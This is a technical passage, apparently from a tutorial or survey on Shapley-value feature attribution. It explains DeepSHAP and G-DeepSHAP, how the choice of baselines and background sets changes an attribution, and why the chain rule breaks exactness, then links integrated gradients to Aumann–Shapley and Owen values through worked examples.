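$$m_{x_i h_j} = \frac{\phi_i(g_j, x)}{x_i - x'_i}, \qquad m_{h_j f} = \frac{\phi_j(f, h)}{h_j - h'_j}.$$

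It then combines them with DeepLIFT's chain rule and multiplies by the feature's difference:

$$m_{x_i f} = \sum_j m_{x_i h_j}\, m_{h_j f}, \qquad \phi_i(f, x) \approx m_{x_i f}\,(x_i - x'_i).$$

DeepSHAP can compute exact Shapley values within each component, but chaining them gives an approximation because it treats every component as if it were linear between the baseline and the input being explained.

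Lundberg and Lee name three kinds of component whose Shapley values can be computed exactly and quickly: linear layers, activation functions with one input, and max pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighboring values. The Shapley multiplier is the weight for a linear layer and the Rescale slope for an activation function. DeepLIFT already uses both, so only the rule for max pooling is new.

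This scheme treats a ReLU unit and its weighted sum as two components. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, describe how, with this split, the Rescale rule finds the exact Shapley value of the weighted sum and then passes it back linearly. The split causes Rescale's error on Example 1, $\text{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$, even though each component has an exact solution.

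### Shapley values of a maximum

The derivative of a maximum is 1 for the largest input and 0 for the others, so a rule based on the derivative gives the largest input all the credit. Lundberg and Lee illustrate the Shapley solution with three men who earn a dollar for each question that the best of them answers correctly. The men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. Either of the first two could have earned the first four dollars alone, so they split those equally. Only the first man could have earned the fifth, so the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, and the multipliers for the first two men are $3/5$ and $2/4$.

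Applying the Shapley formula directly to a maximum of $M$ inputs takes on the order of $M \cdot 2^M$ steps. Lundberg and Lee reduce this to $M^2$ by calculating the probability that each input raises the maximum above each other input. Sort the inputs from largest, $x_{(1)}$, to smallest, $x_{(M)}$, and suppose all of them have the same baseline value $x'$, no higher than any of the inputs. The input in position $r$ raises the maximum from $x_{(k)}$ to $x_{(r)}$ if, among the $k$ largest inputs, $x_{(k)}$ arrives first and $x_{(r)}$ second. That happens in a fraction $1/(k(k-1))$ of all orders. In a further $1/M$ of orders, $x_{(r)}$ arrives before every other input and raises the maximum from the baseline. Its Shapley value is the sum of these contributions:

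$$\phi_{(r)} = \frac{x_{(r)} - x'}{M} + \sum_{k=r+1}^{M} \frac{x_{(r)} - x_{(k)}}{k(k-1)}.$$

For the first man this gives $5/3 + 1/2 + 5/6 = 3$. Each of the $M$ inputs needs at most $M$ terms, which gives the $M^2$ steps.

A conference reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's paper found that the submitted algorithm failed when inputs did not share a baseline value. In the reviewer's example, a max function takes two inputs with values 10 and 6 and baseline values 9 and 0. The first input is at least 9 whether present or absent, so the second can never affect the maximum, and the Shapley values are 1 and 0. The submitted algorithm gave the second input a value of 3. The reviewer later noted that Lundberg and Lee had corrected the issues. Unequal baselines are common because neighboring positions in a pooling layer usually have different values when the baseline is a real image.

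The same reviewer doubted that the algorithm would run efficiently on a GPU, and pointed out that the linear solution only reproduced DeepLIFT's existing rule. Lundberg and Lee also suggested solving components with few inputs by enumeration, but units in many networks have thousands of inputs. To support their approach, Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the three men's earnings, and the answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with DeepLIFT. The reviewer objected that the examples favored SHAP. A preference for Shapley values on one maximum also does not show how accurately DeepSHAP approximates them through many layers. The paper's test on handwritten digits used KernelSHAP to compute the SHAP attributions.

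### From the mean input to a background set

Lundberg and Lee used the mean input, $\mathbb{E}[x]$, as DeepSHAP's single baseline. This choice follows from their simplifying assumption that the model is linear, which a neural network generally is not. Chen and colleagues later complained that the original 2017 description was too brief and informal to show how DeepSHAP differed from DeepLIFT. They define the original DeepSHAP as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with an average baseline.

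Chen and colleagues first presented their correction in 2019. It runs the propagation separately for each baseline and averages the attributions. Shrikumar and colleagues had already suggested averaging over several baselines as a heuristic for DeepLIFT. Chen and colleagues justified it by showing that the marginal Shapley value is the mean of the baseline Shapley values. They still called the corrected method DeepSHAP in a longer preprint in 2021. In the journal version, published in *Nature Communications* in August 2022, they renamed it G-DeepSHAP, for Generalized DeepSHAP, and kept the old name for the 2017 method.

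For a neural network, the corrected algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the network on the explained input and on every baseline in the background set, recording the value of each unit.
2. For each baseline, compute the multipliers from the recorded differences and combine them in one backward pass.
3. Multiply each feature's multiplier by its difference from that baseline.
4. Average the resulting attributions over the background set.

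The multiplication has to come before the averaging because both the multiplier and the difference depend on the baseline. The number of backward passes grows with the size of the background set but not with the number of features, so one explanation with 1,000 baselines takes about 1,000 passes. Chen and colleagues found that 1,000 baselines gave consistent attributions. They recommend repeating the calculation with different random baselines to check this for a given model.

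Example 1 shows what the correction fixes. The explained input is $(1,1)$, where the output is 2. The background set contains $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, where the outputs are 0 and 1. The mean background output is 0.5, so the attributions should sum to $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$.

- The mean baseline is $(0.5, 0)$. The ReLU's input rises from 0 to 2 and its output does the same, so the multiplier is 1 and the attributions are $(1, 1)$.
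- With the baseline $(0,0)$, the multiplier is $2/3$ and the attributions are $(4/3, 2/3)$.
- With the baseline $(1,0)$, the ReLU's input and output both rise from 1 to 2. The multiplier is 1, and since only $b$ differs from the baseline, the attributions are $(0, 1)$.

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale with the mean baseline | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rescale averaged over the background set | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
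| Exact marginal Shapley value | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The mean baseline gives the wrong total because the output at the mean point is 0, while the mean output is 0.5. Rescale's result of $(1, 1)$ is the exact baseline Shapley value for the baseline $(0.5, 0)$, so the entire error comes from the choice of baseline. Averaging over baselines corrects the total and reduces the error for each feature from 0.25 to about 0.08. The remaining error comes from Rescale's treatment of the baseline $(0,0)$, and adding more baselines does not remove errors of this kind. This error also makes $b$ look more important than $a$, although their exact values are equal.

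### Why the total is right at every layer

DeepLIFT's chain rule preserves the total attribution through every layer. Chen and colleagues proved that this holds for any method of solving the individual components, as long as the method satisfies efficiency. For a single baseline $x'$, the attributions of the last component's inputs then sum to $\Delta f = f(x) - f(x')$.

Now suppose that the attributions $R_j$ of the values $h_j$ in some layer sum to $\Delta f$. Let $\phi_{ij}$ be the share of $\Delta h_j$ that the component producing $h_j$ assigns to its input $u_i$, so that $\sum_i \phi_{ij} = \Delta h_j$. The propagated attribution of $u_i$ is $R_i = \sum_j \phi_{ij} R_j / \Delta h_j$, and therefore

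$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j \frac{R_j}{\Delta h_j} \sum_i \phi_{ij} = \sum_j R_j = \Delta f.$$

Repeating the step reaches the features.

If $\Delta h_j = 0$, the ratio is undefined, and Chen and colleagues set it to zero. This doesn't change the total, since a value that equals its baseline has a baseline Shapley value of zero and so no credit to pass on. But it can wrongly give individual features zero credit. For example, for $\text{ReLU}(a - b)$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, $a - b$ is 0 at both the input and the baseline, so both features receive zero. The exact values are $0.5$ for $a$ and $-0.5$ for $b$, because $a$ raises the output if it changes from its baseline before $b$ does, and $b$ then lowers it again. Both pairs sum to zero, so checking the sum would not reveal the error.

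### How the background set changes an explanation

Chen and colleagues tested how the background set affects attributions on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes. They trained a convolutional network to 75.56 percent test accuracy and explained its output for three images of black objects (a plane, a horse and an ostrich). The black pixels received little attribution when the baseline was a single all-black image, as is common for DeepLIFT, but a large share when the baselines were 1,000 random training images.

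This happens because a black pixel does not differ from a black baseline, so its attribution is zero however much the network relies on it. With many baselines, a pixel automatically receives zero only from those that match it. Exact Shapley values computed with a black baseline also give black pixels zero, and Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with integrated gradients and with IME, a sampling method. The experiment is therefore evidence for using several baselines, but it doesn't measure DeepSHAP's accuracy, because Chen and colleagues judged the new attributions more sensible by looking at them, without exact values for comparison.

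The same arithmetic can be useful when the user wants to hold a feature fixed. The 74-year-old man from the first section was a participant in NHANES I, a US national health survey. The network that predicted his fifteen-year mortality had four hidden layers of 100 units and an AUC of 0.872. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who died above a randomly chosen survivor.) Chen and colleagues first used 1,000 random people from the training data as the background set, and then 1,000 men over 60. Everyone in the second set shared the man's sex, so the attribution for sex was exactly zero. Chen and colleagues called this effect a bias when it occurred with the photographs, but they wanted it here because an epidemiologist would compare the man with his peers.

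The larger role of physical activity is harder to interpret. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues suggested that the man was active compared with other older people, who are less active than the general population. In the journal version, they suggested instead that activity may extend active life more at older ages. The change in the attribution is compatible with either explanation.

To choose such groups automatically, they divided the training data into eight clusters by age and sex, and used the cluster closest to the explained person as the background set. They recommend clustering on meaningful features that people cannot change. A narrower group may also produce fewer unrealistic hybrid inputs, since its members are more similar to the explained person. They tested the approach on 1,137 men aged 62 to 75 by replacing features with the group's mean values in order of attribution. Attributions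 computed with the group as the background set identified influential features better than those computed with the general population, although replacing features with the group's mean favors this result.

### Chains of networks, trees and linear models

The efficiency proof does not require the components to be layers of a neural network. Chen and colleagues use this to define a generalized rescale rule for a chain of models in which the outputs of one are inputs to the next. For each baseline, the rule attributes the final output to the last model's inputs. It then divides each input's attribution by that input's change from the baseline and multiplies the result by the preceding model's attributions for that change. Repeating this step back through the chain gives attributions for the original features.

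Each model in a chain can use the method that suits it. Chen and colleagues use DeepLIFT's Rescale rule for neural networks, exact formulas for linear models, and TreeSHAP for decision trees. TreeSHAP quickly computes exact marginal Shapley values for trees, whose outputs change in steps and so have no useful gradients. If every model is linear, the result is exact.

The generalized rescale rule can explain a chain of models that belong to different institutions. For example, a bank's lending model may use a credit score from a company that does not want to reveal how it calculates the score. Sampling methods need to run the whole chain on hybrid inputs, so someone must have access to both models. With the rule, the bank attributes its decision to the score and sends that attribution to the credit company, which divides it among the original features and sends back the results. Both must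 use the same people as baselines, because the credit company divides the attribution separately for each baseline.

Suppose a baseline applicant has a score of 600 and is refused (output 0), while the applicant whose result we are explaining has a score of 700 and is approved (output 1). The credit model is linear, and payment history accounts for 80 of the extra points and account age for 20. The bank attributes the whole change of 1 to the score. The credit company then divides that 1 into $0.8$ for payment history and $0.2$ for account age.

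These shares have the right sum, but they can be wrong even though each model has an exact solution. Suppose the bank approves everyone with a score of at least 675. Payment history alone raises the score to 680, which is enough for approval, and account age makes no difference whether it is added first or second. The exact Shapley values are therefore 1 for payment history and 0 for account age, but the rule gives account age a fifth of the credit. The credit company knows only the total attribution of its score, not the bank's threshold.

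Chen and colleagues simulated such a chain with data on applications for home-equity credit lines. They split the features among three models representing a fraud-scoring company, a credit-scoring company and a bank. The fraud and bank models were tree ensembles, and the credit model was a neural network. The fraud and credit scores were among the most important inputs to the bank's model, but this would tell an applicant little. The generalized rule traced the fraud score largely to the time since the applicant's oldest account was opened, and the credit score to the time since the last missed payment. It was also several orders of magnitude faster than the best sampling methods. No real institutions took part, so the experiment does not show whether companies would agree to cooperate or to share a set of baselines.

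The last model in a chain can also be the loss function, which measures the error of a prediction. The attributions then indicate which features made the prediction worse. Chen and colleagues tested this on a tree model that predicted mortality from later NHANES surveys. They deliberately converted body weight from kilograms to pounds in the 2011–2014 data. Among people who died, the loss attributions showed that the inflated weights had caused many wrong predictions. Among people who survived, the unit error was not clearly visible, because the model associated higher weight with lower mortality and the inflated values made its correct predictions more confident.

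A related group rescale rule adds up the attributions of many features, such as the genes in a biological pathway. Genes that belong to no pathway go into a residual group. Because a gene in two pathways is counted twice, the rule then scales all the group totals so that they add up to the sum of the individual gene attributions. If the group totals initially sum to 0.8 but the individual attributions sum to 0.6, every total shrinks by a quarter.

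Chen and colleagues recommend G-DeepSHAP mainly for debugging models and finding scientific leads. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running an exact method to completion or using a model that people can interpret directly. They argue that neither alternative is feasible for high-stakes lending decisions when several companies keep their models private.

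## What does DeepSHAP assume, and what goes wrong when the assumptions fail?

DeepSHAP assumes that the features are independent and that the network is linear. Every version treats the layers as linear when it combines their multipliers with the chain rule, and the 2017 version also treats the whole model as linear when it replaces the background set with its mean. Lundberg and Lee call independence and linearity optional assumptions that simplify the calculation. Real data usually violate independence and ReLU networks usually violate linearity, and each violation causes a different kind of error.

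### Independent features

Lundberg and Lee set out to compute conditional Shapley values. If the features are independent, the present ones carry no information about the absent ones, and the average can run over the whole background set:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S})\big].$$

If the features are in fact dependent, the values of the absent ones may not fit those of the present ones.

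Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, illustrate the problem with two features that are always equal. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ then never occur, but marginal Shapley values still depend on the model's output for both. The same thing happens in Example 1, $\text{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$, if half of the data points are $(0,0)$ and half are $(1,1)$. For the explained input $(1,1)$, the two value functions are:

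| Features present | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ only | 1.5 | 2 |
| $b$ only | 1 | 2 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 2 | 2 |

The marginal value for $a$ alone is 1.5, the average of the outputs at $(1,1)$, which is 2, and at the impossible input $(1,0)$, which is 1. The conditional value is 2 because $a = 1$ implies $b = 1$. The marginal Shapley values are $(0.75, 0.25)$, as in the first section, and the conditional ones are $(0.5, 0.5)$.

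The training data don't determine the network's output at $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. The network $\text{ReLU}(a + 2b - 1)$ would fit the data equally well, since it has the same outputs at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, but its marginal Shapley values are $(0.25, 0.75)$. The conditional values are the same for both networks.

DeepSHAP runs the network only on the explained input and the baselines, never on these impossible hybrid inputs, and uses the weights to divide the credit. However, the marginal values it approximates are defined using the hybrid inputs, and its results change with the weights in the same way. Its attributions, averaged over the two data points, are $(0.67, 0.33)$ for the first network and $(0.33, 0.67)$ for the second.

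Whether this counts as an error depends on what the user wants to know. Computing marginal values doesn't require assuming independence, and Chen and colleagues defend using them for debugging because these values identify the features that the model actually uses. However, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) speculate in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that hybrid inputs very different from the training data could distort Shapley attributions.

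Chen and colleagues suggest a compromise for users who want correlated features to share credit. Training with regularization or combining several models can make the model spread its reliance across those features, and marginal Shapley values will then spread the credit too.

### A linear model

The 2017 version of DeepSHAP also replaces the average output with the output at the average input:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S})\big] \approx f\big(x_S;\, \mathbb{E}[z_{\bar S}]\big).$$

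For a linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the two sides are equal, and the marginal Shapley value of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$. The two sides can differ for a ReLU.

For a single ReLU unit, using the mean baseline can make the attributions sum to too much but never too little, because ReLU is convex and its output at the mean input is never higher than its mean output. In the previous section's example, the attributions summed to 2 instead of 1.5. In a larger network with negative weights, the total can be too high or too low.

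The mean may also be an input that never occurs. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that averaging a feature that codes sex as 0 or 1 gives a person who is half male and half female. The problem is worse for categories without a natural order, such as occupations coded as numbers. Averaging the attributions over real baselines avoids this problem and also the assumption that the average output equals the output at the average input. DeepSHAP still treats the layers as linear, an approach it inherits from DeepLIFT.

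The assumptions that a user has to make therefore depend on both the version and the quantity that it is supposed to approximate:

| Version | Target | Independent features | Output at mean equals mean output | Layers combine linearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, one chosen baseline | Baseline Shapley value | no | no | yes |
| DeepSHAP (2017), mean baseline | Marginal Shapley value | no | yes | yes |
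| DeepSHAP (2017), mean baseline | Conditional Shapley value | yes | yes | yes |
| G-DeepSHAP, background set | Marginal Shapley value | no | no | yes |
| G-DeepSHAP, background set | Conditional Shapley value | yes | no | yes |

Dependence between features can cause problems even when the model is linear. In Sundararajan and Najmi's linear diabetes model, conditional Shapley values gave credit to features that the model did not use.

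### Why Shapley values do not follow a chain rule

Treating the layers as linear causes errors even with a single baseline. In Example 1, with the explained input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, DeepSHAP computes exact Shapley values for the weighted sum $z = 2a + b - 1$ and for the ReLU separately, but combining them gives attributions of $(1.33, 0.67)$ instead of the network's true Shapley values, $(1.5, 0.5)$.

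The reason is that the ReLU responds differently depending on which feature changes first:

| Order | Feature added | Change in $z$ | Change in output | Output change per unit of $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $b$ | $a$ | $-1$ to $1$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $a$, then $b$ | $b$ | $1$ to $2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $b$, then $a$ | $b$ | $-1$ to $0$ | 0 | 0 |
| $b$, then $a$ | $a$ | $0$ to $2$ | 2 | 1 |

Averaged over the two orders of adding the features, the multiplier through the ReLU should be 0.75 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$. Feature $a$ gets the higher multiplier because its contribution is large enough to switch the unit on by itself, while $b$ only brings $z$ up to the threshold. DeepSHAP applies a single multiplier of $2/3$ to both features.

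In general, the exact Shapley value of input $i$ to a single unit is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,\Delta x_i\,\bar m_i,$$

where $\bar m_i$ is the unit's average slope over the steps at which input $i$ is added. The chain rule replaces every $\bar m_i$ with the overall slope $\Delta y / \Delta z$. This is correct only if $\bar m_i$ is the same for every input that makes a contribution. The Shapley values of the weighted sum record how far each feature moves $z$, but not where $z$ was before the move, and for a nonlinear unit the starting point matters.

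RevealCancel doesn't help here, because $a$ and $b$ both push $z$ upward and so still share a multiplier.

Solving each unit exactly, with its weighted sum and ReLU treated as one component, would correct Example 1 but not the chain rule. Consider the network

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(2a + b) - 1\big),$$

which has the same output as Example 1 for every input. The inner unit rises from 0 to 3, and its exact Shapley values are 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. The outer unit has a single input, so its solution is exact as well. Its output rises by 2 while its input rises by 3, and the chain rule once more gives $(1.33, 0.67)$. Ancona and colleagues make the general point in their 2019 paper: DeepSHAP and RevealCancel approximate Shapley values separately at each layer, but the chain rule that joins the layers "does not hold in general for Shapley values".

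### When DeepSHAP is exact

DeepSHAP is not exact for every composition of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline, although Sarpong and Commey state that it is exact for these networks as well as for linear models. Example 1 has one linear layer, one ReLU and one fixed baseline, and DeepSHAP gives the wrong values. For $\min(a,b)$, which also needs only linear and ReLU layers, the Rescale rule gives $(0,1)$ instead of $(0.5, 0.5)$. The sum of the attributions is always exact for such networks.

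Chen and colleagues make a narrower claim. They describe their method as biased for the marginal Shapley value, meaning that its error does not average out, and prove that it is exact if every component is linear. Their preprint gives the proof. For a chain of linear models with weight matrices $B^1, \dots, B^k$, the differences at the intermediate layers cancel, which leaves

$$B^k \cdots B^2 B^1 (x - x'),$$

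with each feature receiving its own term of the sum. This is also the Shapley solution, because a composition of linear functions is linear.

The proof has a small gap when an intermediate value is the same for the explained input and the baseline. The difference between the two values is then zero, so the proof can't cancel it, and Chen and colleagues' rule sets the ratio to zero. For example, if one linear model computes $a - b$ and the next passes it on unchanged, the rule gives $(0,0)$ at the input $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, but the exact values are $(1,-1)$. DeepLIFT avoids this error by using the ordinary derivative when the difference is close to zero.

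Apart from such zero differences, DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule gives exact baseline Shapley values in several cases:

- Every unit in the network is linear across all the hybrid inputs. For a ReLU, this means that it is either on for all of them or off for all of them. In Example 1, moving the baseline to $(1,0)$ and the explained input to $(2,1)$ keeps the ReLU's input at 1 or more, and DeepSHAP gives the exact values $(2,1)$.
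- Only one feature differs from its baseline value. That feature must then receive the whole change in the output, however nonlinear the network is.
- The features do not interact because each has its own subnetwork, and the output is a weighted sum of the results.
- The network has a single ReLU unit, and all the features that differ from the baseline contribute equally to its input. Symmetry then requires equal shares, which Rescale also gives. This is why it was exact on the saturated network $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$.

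If one of these conditions holds for every baseline in a background set, the average is exact for the marginal Shapley value too.

The first condition is easy to test for units in the first layer. Over all hybrid inputs, the lowest value of $z$ is its baseline value plus all the negative contributions, and the highest is its baseline value plus all the positive ones. In Example 1 with a zero baseline, these limits are $-1$ and 2, which lie on opposite sides of zero, so the unit is not linear across the hybrid inputs. Testing deeper units requires bounds on the values of the units that feed into them. The condition is hard to meet in a network with many features, because many small contributions can add up to a wide range.

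### Implementation invariance

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution method should then give them the same attributions, a property they call implementation invariance. Exact Shapley values with a fixed baseline or background set have this property because they depend only on the network's outputs. DeepLIFT lacks it because its rules also depend on the values inside the network.

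Sundararajan and colleagues prove this with two small networks:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The two networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 after or before the first ReLU. This changes the input to the final ReLU only when $x_1$ is less than 1, and in that case the final ReLU outputs zero in both. The networks therefore compute the same function.

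At the input $(3,1)$ with a zero baseline, both outputs rise from 0 to 1. The Rescale rule handles the two networks as follows:

- In $f$, both inner ReLUs have a multiplier of 1. The final ReLU's input rises from $-1$ to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 0.5. The attributions are $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ and $-1 \times 0.5 = -0.5$.
- In $g$, the ReLU that receives $x_1 - 1$ rises from 0 to 2, so $x_1$ contributes 2 to the final ReLU and $x_2$ contributes $-1$. The final ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The attributions are $2$ and $-1$.

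The exact Shapley values are $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both networks. Rescale is therefore correct for $f$ but wrong for $g$, even though the two networks give the same output for every input.

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule. Derivatives follow it exactly, so a gradient does not depend on how the network arranges its intermediate steps. They state that finite differences do not follow it in general. For a single chain, in which $u$ determines $v$ and $v$ determines $w$, they write $\frac{\Delta w}{\Delta u} \neq \frac{\Delta w}{\Delta v} \frac{\Delta v}{\Delta u}$. This is incorrect as written, because $\Delta v$ cancels and the two sides are equal whenever the denominators are nonzero. The chain rule for finite differences fails only where several inputs meet in a nonlinear unit, as in Example 1. Their pair of networks is still a valid counterexample.

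The failure also breaks a property that Lundberg and Lee used to justify Shapley values. Under their consistency condition, a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same for every subset of the other features. Replacing $f$ with $g$ leaves every contribution of $x_2$ unchanged, but DeepSHAP's attribution to it falls from $-0.5$ to $-1$. SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it is implementation invariant, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes, but DeepSHAP is not. This is another reason to reject the claim that DeepSHAP is exact for ReLU networks, since an exact method would give $f$ and $g$ the same attributions.

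Sundararajan and colleagues worry that training from different starting weights could produce different networks that compute the same function, and that their explanations would then differ for no good reason. Some common differences between equivalent networks, such as the order of the hidden units, do not affect Rescale's attributions. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights does not affect them either, because the unit's multiplier stays the same and the changes in the weights cancel. The attributions can change when equivalent networks place their thresholds in different layers, as $f$ and $g$ do.

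### Why a correct total hides the errors

Efficiency is easy to check by comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in the output. But this gives only one equation for $n$ unknown attributions, so the sum can be correct even when credit is divided wrongly among the features.

| Network | DeepSHAP (Rescale) | Exact baseline Shapley values | Sum of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | $(1.33, 0.67)$ | $(1.5, 0.5)$ | 2 |
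| Example 2, $\min(a,b)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 1 |
| Sundararajan and colleagues' $g$ | $(2, -1)$ | $(1.5, -0.5)$ | 1 |

Chen and colleagues' proof of efficiency requires only that the attributions for each component have the right sum, however the component divides it, so the check can detect little. A rule that gave all the credit at every unit to the first input in the list would also pass.

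A wrong total reveals some problems, such as an operation that the software handles incorrectly, but whether the check catches an error depends on the reference output. Attributions computed with the mean input as the baseline sum correctly to $f(x)$ minus the output at that input, so the user can detect the error from using the mean only by comparing the sum with $f(x)$ minus the mean output.

A user can find a wrong division of credit only by running the network on at least some hybrid inputs, which DeepSHAP was designed to avoid. Chen and colleagues accept this bias in exchange for speed. They advise using other methods when the stakes are high because DeepSHAP doesn't guarantee implementation invariance. An exact Shapley calculation removes the chain-rule error, but the user still has to choose between marginal and conditional values when features are correlated.

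## Is integrated gradients a Shapley value?

Integrated gradients (IG) avoids DeepSHAP's chain-rule error because it uses ordinary derivatives, averaging the network's gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the explained input. The result is a Shapley value, but for a different game from the one that defines baseline Shapley values. In the baseline game, each feature is a single player that changes from its baseline value to its explained value in one step, whereas IG's game divides each feature into infinitely many tiny players that join in random order.

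### Averaging the gradient along a line

Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced IG, define the attribution of feature $i$ as

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the explained input, and all the features move together in proportion. Efficiency follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the line. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over features of $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, so

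$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x').$$

A ReLU network has kinks, but the line usually crosses them at isolated points, which don't affect the integral. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 gradient calls. If the attributions do not sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the average needs more points.

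In Example 1, $\text{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$, the unit's input at $\alpha$ is $3\alpha - 1$, so the unit is on for the last two thirds of the line. The gradient there is $(2,1)$, and IG gives $(4/3, 2/3)$. In Example 2, $\min(a,b)$, the line runs through the points $(3\alpha, \alpha)$. Feature $b$ is always smaller, so the gradient and the IG attributions are both $(0,1)$.

Both results are the same as DeepLIFT's with the Rescale rule. For a single unit, the average slope along the line is $\Delta y/\Delta z$, which is the Rescale multiplier. IG and Rescale therefore agree on any network with one layer of nonlinear units and a linear output, but they can differ in deeper networks. IG gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both of the equivalent networks $f$ and $g$ in the previous section, while Rescale gave different attributions for each. IG's attributions also sum to the right total when a network multiplies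 units together. For $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ at $(2,1)$, IG gives $(0.75, 0.25)$, while the common form of DeepLIFT gave $(1,1)$.

### Cutting features into small pieces

Sundararajan and Najmi connect IG to Shapley values by dividing the change in each feature into $m$ equal steps. Each step is a player, and a feature's attribution is the sum of its steps' Shapley values. With $m = 1$, this is the baseline Shapley value. When $m$ is large, a random order mixes the steps of different features, so after a fraction $t$ of all the steps, close to a fraction $t$ of each feature's steps have been added. The random paths from the baseline to the explained input therefore concentrate around the straight line between them, and for a smooth function the attributions converge to IG as $m$ grows.

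Take $f = a^2 b$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and explained input $(1,1)$. Neither feature raises the output alone, so the baseline Shapley values are $1/2$ each. On the line, $a = b = \alpha$ and the derivatives are $2\alpha^2$ and $\alpha^2$, which integrate to $2/3$ and $1/3$. Feature $a$ gets more because the output is more sensitive to it throughout the line. For a general $m$, the share of $a$ works out to $2/3 - 1/(6m)$:

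| Steps per feature | Share of $a$ | Share of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline Shapley value) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| Infinitely many (IG) | 0.667 | 0.333 |

In Example 2, cutting each feature in half moves the attributions from $(1/2, 1/2)$ to $(1/3, 2/3)$, on the way to IG's $(0,1)$.

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley worked out the theory of the limiting case in *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974). Their games have a continuum of players, none of whom has any weight individually. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, point out that only certain classes of these games have a well-defined value. One such class consists of games of the form

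$$v(S) = f\big(\mu_1(S), \dots, \mu_n(S)\big),$$

where $f$ is smooth, $f(0) = 0$, and $\mu_i(S)$ is the fraction of resource $i$ that the coalition $S$ holds. The value of a coalition is then

$$\varphi(S) = \int_0^1 \sum_i \mu_i(S)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}(t, \dots, t)\,dt.$$

The integral runs along the diagonal, where the players who have arrived hold the same fraction of every resource. We get IG by rescaling each feature so that its baseline value is 0 and its value in the explained input is 1, subtracting the baseline output, and letting resource $i$ be the change in feature $i$. The players who make up feature $i$ hold all of resource $i$ and nothing else, so their joint value is the integral of $\partial f/\partial z_i$, which is $\text{IG}_i$.

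Economists use the Aumann–Shapley value to share the cost of a joint project. Here $x_i$ is the amount that participant $i$ demands, $f(x)$ is the cost of meeting all the demands, and the baseline is no demand. For each unit demanded, a participant pays the average marginal cost of their demand as all demands grow in proportion from zero to their full size. The baseline Shapley value corresponds to the Shapley–Shubik cost-sharing rule, in which each participant's whole demand is added all at once.

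In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, two customers demand 5 units and 1 unit, and the cost is the cube of the total demand, $6^3 = 216$. Under Aumann–Shapley, both customers pay 36 per unit, for totals of 180 and 36. Under Shapley–Shubik, they pay totals of 170 and 46, or 34 and 46 per unit.

### The same integral with a different function

The finite Shapley value is also an integral of a gradient along the diagonal, as Guillermo Owen showed in 1972. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, build on his construction, the multilinear extension of a game. Suppose each player $j$ is present with probability $z_j$, independently of the others. The expected value of the group is

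$$F(z) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{j \in S} z_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - z_j),$$

and Owen's theorem is that

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}(t, \dots, t)\,dt.$$

To see why, suppose each player arrives at a time drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so their order is random. If player $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other player is already there with probability $t$. The partial derivative is the average amount that $i$ adds to the players already there, and integrating over $t$ averages this amount over $i$'s arrival times.

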